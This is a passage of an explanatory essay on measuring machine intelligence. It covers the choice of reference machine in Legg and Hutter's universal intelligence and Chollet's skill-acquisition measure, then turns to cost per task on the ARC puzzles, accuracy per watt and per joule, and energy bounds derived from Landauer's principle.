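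Some practical evidence suggests that ordinary reference machines give sensible results. Legg and Veness obtained the expected ranking of their six agents with the first reference machine they tried. The results stayed qualitatively the same when they changed the number of symbols from 5 to 2, 10 and 20, enlarged the observations, and reversed the order in which the machine outputs observations and rewards. But these are all small variations on one machine. Legg and Veness expect a machine resembling the programming language Lisp to give more weight to environments built from lists, and one resembling Prolog to give more weight to environments with logical rules.

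Legg and Veness also argue that AIXI would score highly on any machine if it could train on sample environments before the test. Training would help against a dogmatic prior if the agent were made to take actions it would never choose. If AIXI were forced to press button B once and then received any reward, that would prove ν false, and AIXI would be free to explore.

### Symmetric machines

In *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence*, Alexander and Hutter (2021) propose a different restriction, that the reference machine be symmetric. They allow rewards from −1 to 1 and give each environment a mirror image that swaps rewards and punishments. A symmetric machine gives an environment and its mirror image the same complexity. Any universal machine can be made symmetric by starting each program with a keyword, POS or NEG, that sets the sign of the rewards.

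An agent that ignores rewards scores exactly 0 on such a machine, because its score in the mirror image of each environment cancels its score in the original. An agent that does nothing, or follows any other fixed sequence of actions, can therefore no longer score close to a high maximum.

A trivial rule that takes very little computation can score almost as well as AIXI if an environment and its mirror image have nearly all the weight. Suppose button A gives a reward of 1/2 in the first round, 1/4 in the second and so on, while button B gives punishments of the same size. In the mirror image, the buttons are reversed. An agent that starts with A and switches after a punishment earns 1 in the original and −1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 0 in the mirror image, for an average of 0.5. No agent can get a higher average, because an agent can't tell which of the two environments it is in before the first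 press.

Alexander and Hutter suggest that the score's dependence on the machine might be useful, since there are many kinds of intelligence. To measure chess intelligence, one could choose a machine on which chess environments have the shortest programs. Υ then becomes much like Goertzel's measure with openly chosen weights, and two people who disagree about a ranking can at least check whether they chose different machines.

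### Should simple environments count more?

Some critics object to favoring simple environments, whichever machine is used. In *Intelligence via ultrafilters*, Samuel Alexander objects that environments of up to about 100 bits almost completely determine Υ. This makes the choice of machine more serious, because an interpreter of a few hundred bits is long enough to rearrange the complexities of all these environments. Alexander also doubts that anyone will prove interesting general facts about Υ, because a result would have to depend on the particular machine or be weak enough to hold on all of them.

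Hibbard argues that Occam's razor may support giving complex environments more weight. The razor favors short programs when a predictor is trying to explain what it has seen. In Υ, however, the programs are environments that test the agent, and longer ones tend to be harder. With infinitely many environments, the weights must eventually approach zero, but Hibbard notes that a finite set could give the complex ones more weight.

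The economists Jeff Dominitz and Charles Manski argue in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* that "simplicity" is vague, and say they know of no serious reason to think simple environments are more likely to be real. Kolmogorov complexity defines simplicity exactly, but only once someone has chosen a reference machine, so part of their objection remains.

Some people prefer to start by eliminating any choice that is never better than some alternative and sometimes worse. Leike and Hutter proved that this step eliminates no agents when they are compared across all computable environments. Ranking the agents therefore requires a further rule, such as a set of weights.

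Equal weights are not a neutral solution, because they can give every agent the same score. Hibbard shows this for finite environments that never return to an earlier state, with equal weight for all those that have the same number of states. In the simplest case, an agent chooses once between two buttons, each of which gives a reward of 0 or 1. Each button gives 1 in two of the four possible environments, so every agent averages 0.5. The same holds with more rounds, because for every environment that gives 1 at some point, there is another that is identical up to then and gives 0.

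A useful measure therefore has to favor environments in which past events help predict future ones. Hibbard recommends measuring program length in an ordinary programming language with numerical operations, because numbers describe much of the physical world. This would deliberately bias the measure toward agents that do well in worlds like ours, and anyone could inspect that bias.

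## Cost and energy in the scoring of trained AI systems, 2019 to 2026

Hibbard wanted a measure that openly favors agents suited to our world. François Chollet, who created a set of puzzles for testing AI, wanted to narrow the measure further. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he rejects a single scale for all possible minds and argues that a useful measure has to start from tasks that matter to humans. He also argues that it should score a system higher the less information the system needs to become good at a task, because a developer can achieve high performance with enough training data or built-in knowledge.

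### Skill gained from limited information

Chollet separates an intelligent system from the *skill program* it produces. If a training algorithm learns a video game, the algorithm is the system and the trained network that plays the game is the skill program. Only the system counts as intelligent. Its score is the average, over a chosen range of tasks, of

ω × θ × Σ p(C) × G / (P + E)

Here θ is the level of skill the task requires and ω is how much we value reaching it. The sum is over all training histories C that get the system to that level, and p(C) is the probability of C.

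The other three quantities describe information. Let S be the shortest program that reaches the required level.

- P, for prior knowledge, is the share of S that the system already contains before training.
- E, for experience, is the relevant new information the system receives during training, divided by the length of S.
- G, the generalization difficulty, is the share of S that is still missing when one has both the untrained system and the shortest program that does best on the training examples.

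Chollet illustrates the last of these with points on a line. A system learns that −0.75 is labeled "false" and 0.15 is labeled "true". One of the shortest rules that fit is "true if x is above 0", but it mislabels the next point, −0.1, which is "true". A longer program that stores the old points and copies the label of the nearest one gets it right. Chollet concludes that the simplest program that fits past data can be poor preparation for new data.

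Suppose S has 100 bits, ω × θ is 1, and three systems always reach the required level.

| | P | E | G | Score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Fast learner | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Slow learner | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Preprogrammed system | 0.95 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The slow learner has to see the same examples several times, and the formula counts their information again each time the system fails to learn it. The preprogrammed system starts with 95 of the 100 bits, so it has almost nothing left to work out.

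Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence weights each environment by its Kolmogorov complexity, so nobody can calculate the score exactly, and it depends on the choice of reference machine. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a discussion written as a dialogue, doubts that everything we call intelligence is efficient skill acquisition, but accepts that acquiring skills efficiently is a sign of intelligence.

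### Computation as an optional extra

Chollet's formula has no term for computation. A system that tests a trillion candidate programs against three examples gets the same score as one that writes the correct program immediately, if both start with the same knowledge and learn equally well from the same examples.

Chollet's "On the Measure of Intelligence" (2019) describes information as the most useful thing to measure for AI research at the time. It also lists quantities that other definitions could penalize, including the time and energy a system uses, the risks it takes while gathering experience, and the computation needed to produce the skill program and to run it. Computation for producing the program matters more when training is computationally intensive, while computation for running it matters more when training data are plentiful but each use is computationally intensive.

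Chollet disagrees with Legg and Hutter about which tasks should count, but neither formula lowers a system's score for using more computation. They omit computation for different reasons. Legg and Hutter argued in 2007 that a definition should not mention limited resources at all. Chollet also suggests that a system that needs little information will often save energy too. Results from 2026 partly support this.

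### Cost per task on the ARC puzzles

Chollet's puzzles, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), directly limit a solver's experience. A task has 3.3 examples on average, each a pair of colored grids, and the solver must construct the second grid of a new pair. Every task in the evaluation set follows its own rule, so practice on other tasks should help little. But the 2019 rules do not limit how much computation a solver can use on each puzzle.

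ARC Prize, which runs competitions on newer versions of the puzzles, now reports that computation in dollars. When ARC-AGI-2 was its newest test, its *ARC-AGI-1 Leaderboard* plotted each system's score against its cost per task and explained that ARC-AGI-2 demanded "both high adaptability and high efficiency". The *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* keeps the plot and gives the reason: "True intelligence isn't just about solving problems, but solving them efficiently".

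Counting cost can reverse the order of two systems on ARC-AGI-2. ARC Prize's *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731* lists a language model that solved 61.4% of the tasks in July 2026, at 4 cents per task. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* presents AlexNot, a program that uses no neural networks. It searches for short rules that fit the examples and needs 30 seconds of processor time per task. The table also includes NVARC, the winner of the 2025 competition.

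| | Score on ARC-AGI-2 | Cost per task | Tasks solved per dollar |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 61.4% | $0.04 | 15 |
| NVARC | 24.0% | $0.20 | 1.2 |
| AlexNot | 13.3% | $0.000035 | 3,800 |

DeepSeek's model solves more than four times as many tasks as AlexNot, but AlexNot solves about 250 times as many per dollar. The comparison is rough because AlexNot's score comes from the public tasks, which developers can study in advance, while the other two scores come from hidden tasks. The dollar figures may also include different costs.

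These differences barely affect the ranking by score per dollar. AlexNot would stay ahead of DeepSeek's model even if it solved only one task in 1,800. This is a reason to distrust the ratio, which, like Goertzel's formula, favors cheap, crude agents. ARC Prize avoids the problem by showing score and cost on separate axes.

### Competing on the same hardware

Teams in the ARC Prize competitions work within a computing budget, which ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* describes as $50 for 120 tasks, or about 42 cents per task. They compete on accuracy and get no credit for spending less. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the best of the 1,455 teams in the 2025 competition reached 24% accuracy.

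Under these rules, AlexNot's speed is useful only if another system can use the time it saves. It finishes all 240 hidden tasks in under five minutes on the competition's hardware, so Case and Danger ran NVARC's solution alongside it. The combination scored 31.53%.

Scores on ARC-AGI-2 rose sharply in 2026. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that the winning entry in the December 4 results solved 91.25% of the private tasks and that four teams passed 85%.

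Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, shows how much such a score can depend on fitting a system to its hardware. Frieder's entry scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard using four graphics processors within a twelve-hour limit. It runs a language model with 176 billion parameters, the numbers a network learns in training. To fit the model and many simultaneous agents onto this hardware, Frieder removed parts of the network, stored much of the rest at three bits per parameter, and moved some of the working memory off the graphics processors. A smaller model speeds up text generation by guessing upcoming text.

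This work determines what the agent can do before the competition's deadline, though most of it would be pointless on a machine with unlimited memory and time. Russell and Subramanian similarly define the best program relative to a given machine.

### When more thinking costs less

ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize launched in March 2026, replaces the grids with small games that have no stated rules or goals. An agent has to discover both by acting, so the number of actions measures how much experience it needs. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize, reports that the model used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels.

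ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra at several levels of reasoning effort and with two *harnesses*, the software that connects the model to the game. The standard harness keeps only the notes the model writes. The other, the Provider Adapter, also keeps the model's earlier reasoning.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter | Provider Adapter, points per $1,000 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Maximum | 62.7% ($26,098) | 98.6% ($17,332) | 5.69 |
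| Extra high | 59.3% ($37,317) | 98.4% ($18,147) | 5.42 |
| High | 54.8% ($40,705) | 99.9% ($18,817) | 5.31 |
| Medium | 38.6% ($48,090) | 98.4% ($19,285) | 5.10 |

With the Provider Adapter, "high" has the best score and "maximum" has the best score per dollar. But their scores are only 1.3 points apart, which is too little to show that either setting is better at the games.

In the three-agent example, the agents that compute more always cost more. But GPT-6 Astra costs less at higher effort because it finishes the games in fewer actions, and every action requires another call to the model. With the standard harness, maximum effort is the cheapest and best of these settings. If cost is a fair guide to energy, this fits Chollet's suggestion that saving information often saves energy too. Measuring only the computation per action would make the cheapest way to finish the game look like the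 most expensive.

The harness, the software around a model, matters as much as the effort. Faisal reports that a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 100% with a provider adapter and 70.3% with the standard harness, where Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with 81.2%. Any cost or score therefore applies to a model and its harness together.

### Accuracy per watt

Prices include profit margins and discounts, so some researchers measure electricity instead. In *Intelligence per Watt*, Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues (2025) tested more than 20 small models on eight types of chip to find out how much of the work of large data-center models could move to such models on personal computers.

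Their million or so questions came half from real chat conversations and half from a collection of reasoning problems, with another 38,500 from two knowledge tests. A chat answer counted as correct if another language model judged it at least as good as a large model's answer. The researchers ran one question at a time and measured the chip's power use every 50 milliseconds. They used two main measures:

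accuracy per watt = average accuracy / average power

accuracy per joule = average accuracy / average energy per question

The table shows each year's best small model on that year's best local chip. The last column follows from the two before it.

| | Accuracy | Accuracy per watt | Average power (watts) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2023: Mixtral-8x7B | 23.2% | 0.00079 | 293 |
| 2024: Llama-3.1-8B | 48.7% | 0.00180 | 271 |
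| 2025: GPT-OSS-120B | 71.3% | 0.00418 | 171 |

Accuracy per watt rose 5.3-fold in two years. Better models account for a factor of 3.1 and better chips for 1.7. Accuracy per joule rose 18-fold. Models again account for a factor of 3.1, but chips account for 5.9 because newer chips also finish sooner.

A watt measures how fast a machine uses energy, so accuracy per watt ignores how long the machine runs. Suppose two systems both have an accuracy of 80% and draw 200 watts, but one takes 2 seconds per answer and the other 2,000. They have the same accuracy per watt, although the second uses a thousand times as much energy. Running a chip at half the speed and half the power would double accuracy per watt without saving any energy. Power is the right thing to limit in a laptop that overheats, but accuracy per joule is a much better way to penalize slow thinking, because accuracy per watt doesn't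 penalize it at all.

Saad-Falcon and colleagues report that both measures rank the systems they tested in the same order. However, both measures depend heavily on the hardware and on how many questions a model answers at once. The same models achieved 6.5 to 7.4 times the accuracy per joule on one data-center chip as on an Apple M4 Max. On data-center hardware, accuracy per joule rose 11- to 20-fold when models answered 64 questions together, as they can when many people use them at the same time, instead of one at a time.

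The study is more convincing where it keeps answer quality constant, because nobody then has to decide how much accuracy a joule is worth. It simulates a system that sends easy questions to small models and the rest to a large one. If the system picks correctly 80% of the time and the questions it misjudges go to the large model, it uses 64% less energy than the large model alone, with no loss of quality.

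### A physical minimum for energy

In *Watts-Per-Intelligence*, Elija Perrier tries to derive the minimum energy that a perfectly engineered intelligent machine would need, which measurements cannot show. The derivation uses Landauer's principle, under which erasing one bit of information at room temperature releases at least 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules of heat.

Perrier begins with Υ, but replaces the infinite sum with a weighted average of performance on a finite list of tasks. Suppose the algorithm has to erase N bits, and the hardware's inefficiency multiplies the energy by an overhead factor F. Then

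energy = F × N × c

The next step is an assumption, that a system's intelligence I is at most proportional to the number of erasures:

I ≤ α × N

Here α is the most intelligence an erasure can produce. N must then be at least I/α, which gives

energy ≥ c × F × I / α

If a score of 1 required 10¹⁵ bit erasures, a machine with no overhead would need about 3 millionths of a joule. A machine that used 200 joules for the same work would have an overhead factor of about 70 million. Perrier compares the same algorithm on an ordinary processor, a graphics processor and a chip that imitates neurons. The ordinary processor moves the most data, so it has the highest overhead and would use the most energy.

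The formula's weak point is α, which Perrier offers no way to measure. Without a value for α, the formula gives no number for any real system. The argument for linking intelligence to erasures is that planning involves comparing possible futures and discarding most of them, which overwrites memory. But a computer can in principle avoid most erasures by keeping its intermediate results and later running the calculation backward, so the number of unavoidable erasures could be far smaller than the number of steps. Perrier acknowledges that the link is an assumption and that it is unclear how widely it holds.

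Perrier's main measure, watts per unit of intelligence, has the same problem as accuracy per watt. Its minimum is c × F / (α × τ), where τ is the time the work takes, so it falls if the machine works more slowly. The version in joules above does not have this problem.

Two further theorems are meant to bound the intelligence a system can gain per unit of energy, including when it changes its own structure. Their inequalities leave out both α and the temperature, so they cannot give a figure in joules either.

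### Υ as the yardstick in 2026

Genewein and colleagues, including Legg and Hutter, cite Perrier's bounds as a complementary perspective on physical limits. They still use Υ, Legg and Hutter's measure of universal intelligence, to explain what more or less intelligence means. They distinguish human-level AI from superintelligence by a significant gap in Υ, but set no exact threshold for either. They treat computation as a way to raise the score and deduct nothing for its use.

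Yet their description of superintelligence includes speed. Such a system should outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on one problem for ten years, and do so in perhaps a tenth of the time. Υ can capture the first condition but not the second. The description is explicitly informal, so it does not contradict the 2007 definition, but it suggests that time is hard to leave out when describing a system people might actually encounter.

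Genewein and colleagues are cautious about how much additional computation increases intelligence, since brute-force approximations of AIXI need rapidly growing amounts of computation for steady gains in Υ. Suppose a program needs ten times as much computation to rise from 0.40 to 0.45, and ten times as much again to reach 0.50. Its Υ has risen steadily, but a measure that divided Υ by computation would have fallen to about 1% of its original value.

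Genewein and colleagues attribute progress in AI mainly to more efficient search, because adding computation to a brute-force method fails on almost everything except toy problems. They estimate that each year hardware provides 1.5 times as much computation per dollar, spending on it grows 2.5-fold, and better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given result by a factor of 3. Together, these multiply AI developers' effective computation by about 10 a year. If each equal gain in Υ required ten times as much effective computation, developers could achieve about one such gain per year.

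### Pretraining as approximate universal prediction

The same report links Υ to how companies train language models. *Pretraining* adjusts a model's parameters on a huge collection of text so that the model gives a higher probability to the actual next word, or part of a word. The usual penalty is −log₂ of that probability, which is also the number of bits an ideal code based on the model would need for the word. Raising a word's probability from 1/4 to 1/2 reduces the penalty from 2 bits to 1. Doing this for each of a million words would shorten the coded text by a million bits.

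Solomonoff's predictor would do this kind of compression ideally. Genewein and colleagues describe pretraining on internet-scale data as a resource-bounded approximation of that predictor, which improves with scale. A predictor would become an agent like AIXI if it also planned, for example by searching through possible plans before acting. Genewein and colleagues say it is an open question whether today's agents do enough of this.

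This account can handle Chollet's example of points on a line, where the shortest rule fails on new data, because Solomonoff's predictor also gives some weight to longer programs. After enough wrong predictions, it would give the most weight to the nearest-neighbor program. The disagreement is about how many wrong predictions a learner can make, and Chollet's puzzles allow very few.

Genewein and colleagues write that AIXI should be compared with a model's architecture and training algorithm, or else be given the same training data as the finished model. Chollet similarly attributes intelligence to the system that learns, not to the program it produces. On either view, a measure of intelligence should take training into account. Cost per task and accuracy per joule leave it out, so they describe how efficiently a finished model works, and a company can improve both by spending more on training.

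### Dollars, joules and operations

A measure that penalizes computation also needs a unit for it, and the possible units change at different rates. Genewein and colleagues estimate that improvements in hardware and algorithms together cut the cost of running a given AI workload by a factor of at least 4 each year. The price of reaching a fixed benchmark score has fallen faster, by a factor of 5 to 10 a year in one estimate they cite and 13 in another, partly because companies compete on price.

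Most of this does not apply to an unchanged model, because better algorithms usually mean a different model or different software. The 1.5-fold yearly gain in computation per dollar does apply, so after ten years an unchanged model that performs the same operations gets about 58 times as much score per dollar, while its score per operation stays the same.

In the three-agent example, suppose a billion steps cost $1 today.

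| | Υ per step | Υ per dollar, today | Υ per dollar, in ten years |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Reflex | 0.014 | 14 million | 811 million |
| Learner | 0.000275 | 275,000 | 16 million |
| Searcher | 0.0000000004 | 0.41 | 23 |

The order is the same in every column because all three agents benefit equally. But if someone tests Reflex today and Learner in ten years, Learner will have the higher score per dollar, even though neither agent has changed. Leaderboards that keep old results make this kind of comparison more likely.

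Even when all systems are tested on the same day, their ranking under a fixed dollar budget can depend on which day that is. A tenth of a cent buys a million steps today, so Learner ranks first and Searcher cannot finish. If the same hardware trend continues for about 17 years, the same amount will buy a billion steps and Searcher will rank first. If the budget is instead fixed at a million steps, Learner ranks first whatever the date.

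Joules have the same problem to a lesser degree, since new chips do more work with the same energy. Operations are the most stable unit, but they are not always equivalent. Saad-Falcon and colleagues found that each step down in numerical precision, which simplifies each operation, cut energy use by a factor of 3 to 3.5.

The choice of cost measure already affects how testers compare commercial models. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) combines many benchmarks into one score and shows which models are on the *frontier*, where no other model is both cheaper and at least as good. GPT-6.2 Sol matches GPT-6 Astra's score at about 15% of the cost per task, so Sol ranks above Astra even if score isn't divided by cost. The frontier includes models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta when Artificial Analysis measures cost in dollars per task, but none from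 Meta when it counts the amount of text a model generates per task instead.
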